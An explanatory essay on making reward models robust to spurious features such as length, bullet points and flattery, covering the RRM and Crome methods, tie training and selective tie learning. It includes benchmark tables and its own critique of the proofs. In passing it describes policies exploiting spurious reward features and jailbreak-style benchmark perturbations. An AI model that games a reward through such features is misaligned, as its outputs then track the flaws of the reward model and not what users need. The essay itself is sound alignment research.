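If someone suspects that a reward model favors length or jargon, an editor can write pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. But reward models also respond to features nobody thinks to check, such as a stock opening phrase, an emoji or bold text. Two methods try to reduce the influence of such features without a list of them. RRM (robust reward model) augments the data with responses taken from other prompts. Crome (causally robust reward modeling) has a language model name the features that should matter, then edits responses to change those features.

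### RRM: labelling borrowed responses

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It contains a prompt X, two responses Y₁ and Y₂, and a label C that records which response won. The signal S measures how much better one response meets the prompt's needs than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. The artifact A stands for everything that depends on the responses alone, such as length or formatting. Liu and colleagues assume that only S should determine the label, so the graph they want the reward model to learn has no arrow from A to C.

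When S and A are perfectly correlated, we can't tell from ordinary comparisons whether this arrow exists, just as we can't separate the weights of two features that always coincide. But moving a response to another prompt changes S and not A. For example, a guide to resetting a router keeps its length and bullet points when it is paired with a prompt about pasta, but it no longer helps the reader.

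For each prompt, Liu and colleagues draw two other examples at random. The three examples contain six responses: the winner and loser for this prompt, and four responses to other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs, and a simple rule labels each of them under the original prompt:

- If both responses are on-topic, the original label stands (1 pair).
- If one is on-topic and the other off-topic, the on-topic response wins (2 × 4 = 8 pairs).
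- If both are off-topic, they tie (4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs).

This gives 14 new pairs per prompt without any new text or human judgement. The rule assumes that even the losing response is better than an answer to a different question. This assumption is usually safe, because a language model normally wrote the losing response for that prompt.

Suppose that, in the original pairs, 60% of winning responses and 40% of losing ones contain bullet points, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the eight pairs that compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one, original winners and losers appear equally often on each side, so bullet points are equally common on both. Over all nine pairs that have a winner, the gap shrinks to a ninth, or about 2 percentage points. The same is true of every property that depends only on the response, including those that nobody has noticed.

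### Filtering the new pairs

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets. They trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, to read a prompt with both responses and output the probability that one is better. Such a model can learn from ties directly, with 0.5 as the target probability.

Generating fourteen new pairs for each original would produce 9.8 million, most of them too easy to teach the model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept only the pairs for which its probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million new pairs, roughly a third of those scored, and brought the training set to 2.4 million.

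The filter also selects the most useful ties. A tie passes only if the ordinary model gives one of two off-topic responses at least a 70% chance of winning. Relevance is unlikely to explain that preference, so the remaining ties mostly involve features that the model overuses. But the filter is also more likely to keep wrongly labelled pairs, because a good reward model gives a higher score to the response that was wrongly labelled as worse.

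### Results of RRM

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat comparisons and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

To test the effect on behaviour, Liu and colleagues had each reward model rank five responses per prompt. They then trained a policy on the best and worst of the five with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make preferred responses more likely. The table below includes scores from MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10.

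| Measure | Ordinary reward | RRM | RRM without off-topic ties | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 wins, corrected for length | 33.46% | 52.49% | 51.73% | 48.29% |
| AlpacaEval-2 wins, uncorrected | 41.07% | 43.31% | 43.24% | 37.13% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.27 | 8.31 | 8.44 | 8.39 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 2,416 | 1,723 | 1,722 | 1,559 |

The policy trained on RRM has a length-corrected win rate 19 points higher than the ordinary policy's, but an uncorrected win rate only 2 points higher, and its answers are nearly 30% shorter. ODIN, which targets length alone, achieves most of the same improvement and scores slightly higher on MT-Bench. Most of RRM's measured benefit therefore seems to come from addressing length, which was already widely known to be a spurious feature.

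### Does indifference carry over to on-topic responses?

In Proposition 3.2, Liu and colleagues claim that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal arrow from A to C, which is a stronger claim than statistical balance. In the proof, they argue that such an arrow would contradict two independence relations that the added pairs enforce.

One relation is that A carries no further information about the label given both responses. But the responses determine an artifact such as length, so this relation holds whether or not the labels depend on length. The other relation is that A and C are independent given S. The added pairs satisfy it by construction, but the original pairs stay in the training set, and their labels may still depend on A. The proof is also about the labels, whereas a policy's behaviour depends on the function the network learns from them.

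A small example shows the gap. Let t be 1 for an on-topic response and 0 for an off-topic one, and let K be a large bonus for being on-topic. As before, x is the causal feature and z the spurious one. Two possible rewards are

additive: r = Kt + w₁tx + w₂z

gated: r = t(K + w₁x + w₂z).

Under the additive reward, two off-topic responses differ by w₂Δz, so a tie pushes w₂ towards zero, and the spurious feature loses its influence on on-topic responses too. Under the gated reward, every off-topic response scores zero. The six ties therefore fit perfectly and, with a large K, the on-topic response wins in the eight mixed pairs, whatever the value of w₂. The original pair still has probability σ(w₁Δx + w₂Δz). If the two features coincide in that pair, the 14 new pairs do not help separate them.

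Liu and colleagues indirectly tested whether a network learns something closer to the additive or the gated reward by planting an artifact. They put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the winning responses in the training data and retrained both reward models. They then added the same words to between 5% and 50% of new responses and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked responses with the planted words less often than the ordinary model did. The new responses were all on-topic, and the words had appeared only in winners among the original pairs, so ignoring them lowered RRM's accuracy somewhat on those pairs. At least some indifference to the words therefore carried over. However, a fixed phrase is an easy case because it is unrelated to the response's content.

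The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-corrected win rate fell by less than a point and the MT-Bench score rose slightly. Either what is learned from the ties does not carry over well, or it is already learned from the pairs that match an on-topic response with an off-topic one.

### Crome: editing along the causal features

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced Crome, which also varies quality among on-topic responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments in a conference paper with the same title. The method has five steps:

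1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, reads a prompt with its responses and names five features that should determine quality, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites the losing response five times, improving one feature each time, and the winning response five times, worsening one feature each time. The improved version beats the original loser, and the original winner beats the worsened version.
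3. The developers take pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, place them under an unrelated prompt and label them as ties.
4. They check the pairs and apply the same filter as RRM, with the same threshold of 0.2.
5. They train the reward model on the original pairs, the edited pairs and the ties together.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference in reward. Its slope, σ(Δ) − ½, is zero when the two scores are equal, so the tie then stops changing the model. The process creates roughly 600,000 edited pairs and 60,000 ties from about 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. After checking and filtering, the full training set has about 210,000 pairs, 3.5 times as many as the original.

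If an edit changes only the causal feature, Δz is zero, so the edited pairs do not lower w₂ directly, like the equal-length pairs of Kim and colleagues. They raise w₁, which then explains more of the original labels, so those labels do less to raise w₂. Srivastava and colleagues prove that in an idealized linear setting, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, which would explain why nobody has to list them.

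The proof assumes that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one, which real edits violate. In one of the printed examples, the language model improves the accuracy of an answer about the causes of global warming, but it also adds an explanation of how gases trap heat and how dark surfaces absorb radiation. The improved answer is labeled as preferred, so training on the pair also rewards elaboration. The ties are meant to cancel such side effects by labeling the same two answers as equal under an unrelated prompt. But a reward model can fit these ties and still favor elaboration if it rewards elaboration only in on-topic responses.

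### Results of Crome

The next table compares three reward models that Srivastava and colleagues trained from Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback data. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as typos, paraphrases or irrelevant web addresses. The bottom row shows the share of harmful prompts on which the attack succeeded when each reward model chose the best of 32 responses.

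| Measure | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback comparisons | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench, correct answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| AlpacaEval-2 wins after DPO, corrected for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |
| AlpacaEval-2 wins after DPO, uncorrected | 77.7% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
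| Average answer length after DPO | 3,572 | 3,774 | 3,445 |
| Successful attacks, best of 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome would have ranked last by held-out accuracy, so that measure is again weak evidence of which feature a reward model relies on. The comparisons in which the correct answer is shorter are close to a test with the length correlation reversed, and Crome beats RRM on them by more than 15 points.

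Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench varied widely by type of change. It averaged 9.1 points over 23 changes, four of which add jailbreak instructions, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The lead was between 28 and 51 points on three of these four, but only about 2 points on the fourth. Over the other 19 changes, it averaged about 4 points. When the change appended the losing piece of code to the winning one, and vice versa, Crome scored 31 points lower than RRM.

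In best-of-n selection, a reward model picks one of n sampled responses. GPT-4 compared the responses picked by Crome and RRM. With n = 4, it preferred Crome's in 28% of cases and RRM's in 14%, and called the rest ties. With n = 32, it preferred Crome's in 45% and RRM's in 22%. On harmful prompts, however, every reward model's selections became less safe as n grew. Between n = 2 and n = 32, the rate of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward and less steeply, from 32.2% to 39.4%, with Crome.

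Srivastava and colleagues also trained models with the ties removed or replaced, and the results bear on whether indifference carries over. The model trained on the edited pairs alone scored 3.5 points above RRM on RewardBench, and adding off-topic ties raised this lead to 5.4. The gain came mainly from the harder chat comparisons, where the model trained without ties had scored 7 points below RRM. On reWordBench, which tests robustness, the model trained without ties led RRM by 9.2 points, and adding off-topic ties lowered the lead to 8.1. Replacing them with ties between on-topic responses with matching content raised it to 12.5. If indifference carried over fully, the off-topic ties should have raised the lead on reWordBench too.

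### When the language model names the wrong features

In step 2, the improved response is always the preferred one, so the reward model learns to reward whichever features the language model names. To test how much the choice of features matters, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the named features with five that are usually spurious: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly.

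A language model is more likely to name four good features and one that merely sounds good, such as a professional tone, than to get all five wrong. The filter does not catch this mistake. If the ordinary reward model correctly ignores tone, it gives the more professional version a 50% chance of being preferred, but the label is 100%, so the pair easily passes. Because each such pair is labeled with a strict preference, training increases the weight on tone.

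A weaker language model also makes the method less effective. With Gemma-3-27B naming the features and editing the responses, the RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2% and accuracy on reWordBench from 73.1% to 67.9%. Both scores are still higher than RRM's.

Crome does more than copy the language model's judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% when it judged the RewardBench comparisons itself, and the reward model trained with its edits scored 87.9%. These scores don't rule out a shared bias, however. If Gemini and the benchmark's labels are both biased towards a professional tone, a reward model that has learned to reward that tone will not score lower for it.

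### One example: a bias towards bullet points

Suppose a reward model overrates bullet points. A user asks how to reset a router. The winning answer is a correct list of steps, and the losing one is a vague paragraph.

RRM might take a bulleted recipe and a condolence letter in prose from other prompts, pair them under the router prompt, and label them a tie. The ordinary reward model gives the recipe an 80% chance of being preferred because of its bullets, so the pair passes the filter, and training pulls the probability towards 50%. The vague paragraph about routers is also labelled better than the recipe, which is evidence that bullets don't make up for irrelevance. But no new pair compares a list and a paragraph that both answer the router question.

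Crome might identify accuracy as a causal feature. The language model then makes the list worse by changing it to give the wrong button, and makes the paragraph better by adding the correct one. Each edited answer is paired with its original, so one pair contains two lists and the other contains two paragraphs. The reward model learns to value accuracy within each format but gets no direct evidence about the format itself. If the language model also identifies clarity as a causal feature, it may well improve the paragraph by turning it into a list. The list is labeled as better in that pair, which strengthens the bias toward lists. To compensate, Crome places the list and the paragraph under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie.

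Srivastava and colleagues use bullet points as an example, and explain that training on the ties teaches a reward model to reward bullets only if the content is relevant. This is the gated reward, so a policy that writes on-topic answers would still gain from adding bullets. Removing the bias directly requires pairs of on-topic answers with the same content but different formats, as in single-feature edits and on-topic ties.

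### Later comparisons

RRM's benefits vary considerably between studies. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining it on 70,000 of the comparisons Liu and colleagues had used. The study fitted Bradley–Terry models, which score each response separately, and handled ties by penalizing the squared difference in reward. The table shows how many points RRM gained or lost on RewardBench compared with an ordinary reward model in the same study.

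| Study and model | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 9B, pairwise | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B, pairwise | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B, Bradley–Terry | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 | +4.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B, Bradley–Terry | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B, Bradley–Terry | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 | 0.0 |

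Only the gain on harder chat comparisons appears in every row. Both later papers promote a competing method, so their authors had less reason to tune RRM carefully, and the datasets and treatment of ties also differ. Still, a plausible explanation for the losses on safety is that RRM treats everything that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artifact, but a dangerous response may be dangerous under any prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can label a safe and an unsafe response as a tie, or make an unsafe response the winner. For example, a refusal taken from another harmful request may suit the new one, yet the rules rank it below an on-topic response that gives the harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues suggest removing such pairs with a separate safety model, but did not test this.

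The effect on length doesn't replicate cleanly either. Liu and colleagues found that the policy trained on RRM wrote much shorter answers than the one trained on the ordinary reward, but Srivastava and colleagues found that it wrote slightly longer ones.

Lu and colleagues offer an alternative that adds no comparisons to the training data. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, and use the reconstruction error to adjust the training loss. They assume that the prompt is easier to recover from a response that meets its intent. With the larger model, this method's accuracy on RewardBench, weighted by the number of comparisons, was 86.8%, against 85.9% for RRM. With the smaller model, it was 74.5%, against 75.5% for RRM. The method also lowered accuracy on safety, though much less than RRM did. Reconstruction error can be high for a refusal, as it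 is for an off-topic response, so Lu and colleagues had to switch the adjustment off for about 7% of the training pairs.

They did not test Crome, and the evidence for it comes from its own developers. Its lead over RRM also depends on the training data. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, the lead shrank from 5.3 to 1.8 points on RewardBench and to 1.9 points on reWordBench. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, Crome had the highest overall score but did worse than the ordinary reward model on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

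### Costs

| Cost | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | About 1.7 million after filtering | About 150,000 after filtering |
| New human labels | None | None |
| Model calls | No new text, but a reward model scores about 4.9 million pairs | About 600,000 rewrites, plus calls to name features, check edits and score pairs |
| Extra training | A second reward model, on 3.4 times the original data | A second reward model, on about 3.5 times the original data |

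Srivastava and colleagues estimate that the rewrites cost about $120, counting only the language model's output, and that training RRM on their data costs about $300. Spending the difference on more data for RRM does not close its gap with Crome. With 50% more training examples, RRM's RewardBench average stayed at about 82.5%, while Crome still reached about 86% when trained on a third less data.

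Both methods address spurious features that always or nearly always coincide with causal ones. RRM works only on features that don't depend on the prompt. It can't balance sycophancy, because whether a response flatters the user depends on the opinion stated in the prompt, and a response borrowed from another prompt rarely mentions that opinion. The labels it constructs can weaken a bias in the human labels, but the biased comparisons stay in the training set. Crome can counter biased labels more directly if the language model doesn't share the bias. Neither method can supply a causal feature that is missing from the reward model's input.

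## Adding equally good pairs and choosing which to add

If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, something other than quality must explain the gap. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes adding such pairs, called ties, to ordinary comparisons, called strict preferences. RRM and Crome mostly build ties from answers to other prompts, whereas tie training can use two answers to the prompt at hand. The model then learns to score equally good answers equally in the setting where a policy will use it.

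Moya and colleagues study DPO, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model and needs no separate reward model. The score of a response y to a prompt x is β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps π close to π₀. The theory also covers ordinary reward models, with β = 1.

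### What counts as a tie

Two responses to a prompt form a tie if they are equally good by the person's own standard. For their proofs, Moya and colleagues use a narrower construction in which the responses have the same causal features and differ only in spurious ones. The broader definition also includes pairs in which one response is a little more accurate, the other is a little clearer, and the two advantages balance. A correct reward scores these responses equally, so training on the tie doesn't distort it.

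It is easy, however, to misjudge whether two texts are equally good. One published example pairs a hotel description, "Excellent service, prime location", with a version that adds a detailed list of amenities. The researchers treat the two as differing in length but not in quality, but a traveller who wants a pool would find the version with the list more useful.

Each tie enters the training data as an ordinary comparison with a randomly chosen winner. The pair can also be included twice, once with each response as the winner. Random labels need half as many entries but leave some imbalance. With 500 ties that differ in length, the longer response will typically win about 48% to 52% of the time. The score gap that best fits a 52% share is 0.08 points, so the imbalance hardly matters. If the longer response won every time, the ties would teach the model to prefer longer responses.

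### Why the score gap shrinks

Suppose a reward model scores the longer of two equally good answers 1 point higher, and a coin flip decides which answer is labelled the winner. If the longer answer wins, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has size 0.27, the probability that the model gave to the shorter answer, and widens the gap. If the shorter answer wins, the gradient has size 0.73 and narrows the gap. Averaged over both labels, the gradient has size 0.23 and moves the gap towards zero.

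The two pushes differ because the loss is convex, meaning each further point of error adds more loss than the one before. The average loss over both labels is 0.81 at a gap of 1 point and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal. For a gap of m, the net push is the slope of Crome's tie loss, σ(m) − ½ = ½ tanh(m/2). Since the causal features of the two answers are the same, changing their weights can't close the gap. Training has to reduce the weights on the features that differ, even if nobody has identified them.

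### The weights that training settles on

To find out when spurious weights arise, Moya and colleagues analyse a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let Δφ be the list of feature differences between winner and loser, and let θ be the list of changes in the weights since the start of training. The loss on one comparison is −log σ(βθ·Δφ), and its gradient is −β σ(−βθ·Δφ) Δφ. When the score gap t = βθ·Δφ is small, σ(−t) is approximately ½ − t/4, with an error below 0.02 for gaps of up to 1 point. Averaging over all comparisons then gives the gradient

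−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, so it records how much more of each feature winners have than losers. Σ is the matrix of average products of the feature differences. Training stops when the gradient is zero, which happens at

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

With one causal feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), this is a pair of equations:

Σcc θc + Σcs θs = (2/β) μc

Σsc θc + Σss θs = (2/β) μs

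Σcc and Σss are the average squared differences in each feature, and Σsc = Σcs is their cross-moment, the average product of the two differences. Solving for the spurious weight gives

θs = (2/β) (μs − Σsc Σcc⁻¹ μc) / (Σss − Σsc Σcc⁻¹ Σcs).

The number of comparisons does not appear in this formula. More comparisons from the same source improve the estimates of μ and Σ, but they don't change the weight that training converges to.

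Moya and colleagues identify two ways a spurious feature can get a nonzero weight, θs. If winners have more of the spurious feature on average, μs is not zero. If the spurious feature varies together with the causal one, Σsc is not zero. They prove that when either condition holds, θs is "generically" nonzero, meaning that the values of μ and Σ that make θs zero have zero volume among all possible values.

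### Correlation alone is not enough

The exceptions include the most important case. In real data μ and Σ can't vary independently, because the way people choose winners links them. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model and give weight w to the causal feature alone. Take two options in random order, and let Dc and Ds be the differences between them in the two features. The option listed first wins with probability σ(wDc), or about ½ + wDc/4 when the difference is small. Averaging winner minus loser then gives

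μc = (w/2) Σcc and μs = (w/2) Σsc.

It follows that Σsc Σcc⁻¹ μc = (w/2) Σsc = μs, so the numerator in the formula for θs is zero. Winners have more of the spurious feature on average, but the causal feature fully accounts for this.

The cancellation also holds without the approximation if the labels come from a Bradley–Terry model with no weight on the spurious feature, because that model minimizes the full expected loss. Within the approximation, it holds for any way of choosing winners by the causal feature alone, as long as the average spurious difference is a linear function of the causal difference, as it is when the features are jointly normal.

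The theorem is correct, since it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry labels. But it does not follow that honest labels and a correlation are enough to produce a spurious weight regardless of how much data there is.

Suppose β = 1, both features have an average squared difference of 1, their cross-moment is 0.8, and μc = 0.2. Labels based on the causal feature alone then give μs = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If μs is slightly higher, at 0.18, the result is the same as if people gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.11. The last three rows add ties whose average squared spurious difference is also 1. The right-hand column shows the better option's lead when it has one unit more of the causal feature and one unit less of the spurious feature.

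| Training data | Causal weight | Spurious weight | Lead when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| μs = 0.16, no ties | 0.400 | 0 | 0.40 |
| μs = 0.18, no ties | 0.311 | 0.111 | 0.20 |
| μs = 0.18, 10% ties | 0.332 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
| μs = 0.18, 30% ties | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| μs = 0.18, 50% ties | 0.376 | 0.029 | 0.35 |

An excess of only 0.02 in μs halves the lead. With 30% ties, the model recovers about half of what it lost. When the features agree, its lead only moves from 0.42 to 0.41, so a test on ordinary comparisons would not show the improvement.

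Stopping training early can also leave a spurious weight, even with honest labels. The first gradient step is proportional to μ, so it raises both weights. In the top row of the table, the spurious weight rises to about 0.135, when the causal weight is 0.23, and then takes much longer to return to zero.

### What the linear experiments show

Moya and colleagues' experiments on linear models support this narrower reading. In their main check of the formula, the simulated judges' choices depended on both spurious and causal features, so the spurious weights the researchers measured reflect biased labels.

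In another run, the judges used only the causal features, and the researchers trained on 10,000 comparisons for 15,000 steps. The total spurious weight rose above the predicted value, then drifted down but was still above it at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute the difference to score gaps that had grown too large for the approximation, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern.

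A third experiment is harder to explain. The judges again used only the causal features, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the spurious ones, and the training sets grew to 50,000 comparisons. In-distribution accuracy rose slightly, but when the spurious features changed sign, accuracy levelled off just below chance. Because the labels depended only on the causal features, the spurious weights should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and the sign change should hardly matter. The researchers also capped the size of the weights. The cap can preserve some spurious weight, but by a rough calculation not enough to lower accuracy to chance. The experiment may have differed from its description, so it is weak evidence that correlation alone causes the failure.

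*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses simulated data in which labels depend only on true quality, but the model sees the causal features only as noisy readings of that quality. The spurious features therefore add information, as a stand-in does when a causal feature is missing from the input. Using them improves predictions on the training distribution, and removing them makes those predictions worse. Training the linear model on the full pool of 500 ties lowered its accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 86.0% to 84.2% and raised its accuracy when the spurious features were uninformative from 71.0% to 81.1%.

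Spurious weights therefore come from biased labels, imperfect inputs, too little data or unfinished training. All of these are common, so ties are still useful, but how much they help depends on the cause.

### Why a few ties can be enough

The linear model also predicts how many ties one needs. Let α be the share of strict preferences in the data and τ the average squared spurious difference in the ties. Adding the ties multiplies the spurious weight by

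αS / (αS + (1 − α)τ), where S = Σss − Σsc Σcc⁻¹ Σcs.

S is the part of the spurious feature's variation that the causal feature does not explain. In the numerical example, S is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and 30% ties multiply the spurious weight by 0.46.

Ties help most when the two features are hardest to separate. With a cross-moment of 0.99, S is 0.02, and 10% ties remove 85% of the spurious weight. The reciprocal of S is the variance inflation factor of about 50 discussed earlier for nearly coinciding features. Ordinary comparisons barely constrain how the weight is divided between such features, so a small share of ties can largely determine the split. If the features always coincide, S is zero, and any share of ties removes all the spurious weight in this model. Strict preferences are still necessary, because ties with matching causal features can't show whether more of a causal feature is good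 or bad.

When there are several spurious features, training on ties that differ in only one of them can make the model rely more on another. For example, if long answers also tend to contain lists, a model that stops rewarding length may reward lists more. Moya and colleagues prove their general result under the extra assumption that ties don't have this kind of side effect. In practice, ties should vary in many ways at once.

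### Neural networks and hotel recommendations

To test ties outside the linear model, Moya and colleagues passed causal and spurious features through a random nonlinear function and trained a small neural network on the output. With only strict preferences, accuracy on a reversed-correlation test stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When 25% of the pairs were ties, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs (8,000 ties). The ties had little visible effect in small training sets.

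Without ties, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features favoured the better option than when they favoured the worse one. Adding ties only reduced this difference to about 45 points.

The researchers then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two hotels. A formula defined each hotel's quality from properties such as price, distance and star rating. Details such as building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality, but in the training data their correlation with quality was 0.99.

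The researchers made ties by pairing hotels of nearly equal quality. In informative ties, the irrelevant details differed as much as possible, while in uninformative ties they varied with quality and were therefore similar for both hotels. Both sets had the same number of ties, equivalent to 30%.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
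| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties helped, and performance on ordinary comparisons barely dropped. The models trained with ties had more training data than the model trained without them, but this can't explain the 10-point difference between the two kinds of tie on the reversed test.

The bottom row is puzzling because the model did worst when the correlation was removed. A model that ignores the irrelevant details should score about the same on all three tests. One that still relies on them should do worst when the correlation is reversed, and one that has learned to penalize them should do best on that test. Removing the correlation may have produced unfamiliar combinations, such as an old building with a huge lobby and hardly any staff. The gain is large, but it comes from one small model and artificial descriptions.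 Moya and colleagues did not test ties on natural preference data.

### Choosing which ties to add

If a model already scores two equally good answers the same, training on that tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore starts with a large pool of ties and looks for the few that would reduce spurious reliance most. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on the strict preferences alone.
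2. Use this model to score both responses in every tie.
3. Rank the ties and keep the best k.
4. Train a new model from the original starting point on the strict preferences and the selected ties.

The ideal ranking uses each tie's influence, an estimate of how much adding it would reduce spurious reliance. The researchers measure reliance as the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap. They then calculate how the trained weights would move if the tie entered the data with a very small weight. For tie j, the predicted reduction is

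Aj = (β/2N) tanh(mj/2) aj,

where N is the number of strict preferences and mj is the score gap on the tie. The tanh term is the strength of the tie's push. The alignment aj measures whether that push reduces the model's current reliance once the other weights have readjusted. It can point the wrong way, in which case the tie makes the problem worse.

The researchers checked the formula on a linear model by adding each tie separately and retraining. The formula's predictions differed from the observed changes by 4.2% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

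Calculating influence in a large model takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. Calculating the score gap, m, only requires running the model on each response. If the spurious differences among the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, the expected influence of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2). This increases with the size of the gap, so one can rank ties by their absolute score gap. A tie with a gap of 2 points then has about 12 times the expected influence of one with a gap of half a point. RRM's filter follows the same principle, and its 70% threshold for ties corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points.

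The researchers tested the ranking on two tasks with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The first was a new version of the hotel task, in which they made ties by replacing seven irrelevant details of the winning hotel with those of a random one. In the second, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the safe response contained more blue-diamond emojis in about 97% of training pairs. The ties here were pairs of safe responses, one with the emojis and one without. The table shows accuracy on the reversed-correlation test after adding 500 ties.

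| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, adding 300 selected ties worked better than adding 750 random ones. The ranking that takes less compute matched the influence ranking on the hotel data and did better on the emoji data. The advantage of selected ties over random ones shrinks as k, the number added, approaches the size of the pool, because both methods then choose nearly the same ties.

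A high score on the reversed test can be misleading, because a model that penalizes the spurious feature also scores well. The researchers therefore also tested the models on data where the spurious features carried no information. The linear model scored 80.2% on this test with 100 selected ties, compared with 77.1% with random ties. The neural network scored 73.8% with 500 selected ties, compared with 71.1% with random ties. These gains are smaller than those on the reversed test, but they are more convincing evidence that the models rely less on the spurious features.

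The edits in these experiments guaranteed that the two responses were equally good. In a natural pool, ranking by score gap could do harm, because a large gap may also mean that one response is better. Suppose 100 of 2,000 supposed ties are false, and the model correctly scores the two responses far apart in each. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of these false ties, but the 200 pairs with the largest gaps could contain all 100. Someone therefore needs to check the selected pairs for real differences in quality.

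### Ties chosen by fallible judges

A more basic objection to tie training is that nobody can observe whether two answers are truly equally good. One critic considered labels that follow a quick impression of each answer, where a slower judgement tracks quality better but shares many of the same errors. The method's developers agree that ties based on the slower judgement can't make a model better than that judgement, but say these ties still reduce the weight on whatever impresses people at first glance, and on any other spurious features that differ within the pairs.

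Each side is partly right, as a simple model shows. Suppose a quick judge rates answers by quality plus flattery, while a careful judge gives flattery only a fifth of that weight. If the careful judge rates two answers as equal and one has an extra unit of flattery, that answer must be 0.2 units worse in quality. A reward with weight a on quality and b on flattery gives this pair a score gap of b − 0.2a, so training on the tie pushes b towards 0.2a rather than zero. If the strict preferences come from the quick judge, they push b towards a, and the trained reward ends up in between. The ties therefore reduce the weight on flattery, but they also pass on the careful judge's remaining bias.

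If the quick judge also chooses the ties, they don't help at all. The flattering answer in each pair is then one unit worse in quality, so the tie teaches the model that a unit of flattery makes up for a unit of quality. This is a problem for one of the easiest ways to collect ties, letting ordinary raters mark two answers as equally good.

Another approach is to have a language model change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, and then ask people to verify that the quality is the same. A judge who likes flattery would tend to reject pairs in which only one answer flatters the user, because they would not look equal to her. The remaining ties would vary in length and formatting but hardly in flattery, so they could not correct the bias. If all available judges share a bias, someone still has to label pairs as ties based on how they were made. For most biases, the practical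 advantage of ties is that people can judge a small set much more carefully than a whole preference dataset.

### Ties compared with other pairs

Instead of treating two nearly equal answers as a tie, one could ask which is slightly better. If these judgements are correct, the pairs also provide a little information about quality. But spurious features distort close judgements most. Suppose the careful judge compares two answers, and the better one has 0.1 units more quality and one unit less flattery. She gives it a net score of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and chooses it only 47.5% of the time. If it had a full unit more quality, she would choose it 69% of the time. Slight preferences can therefore reinforce the bias, and they take more work to collect than ties.

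Another option is to choose pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they added jargon to losing answers. Such a pair pushes the model away from the spurious feature more strongly than a tie does. The table shows how strong the push is, depending on how much higher the model scores the answer with more of the feature.

| Score gap | Tie | Strict preference against the feature |
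|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

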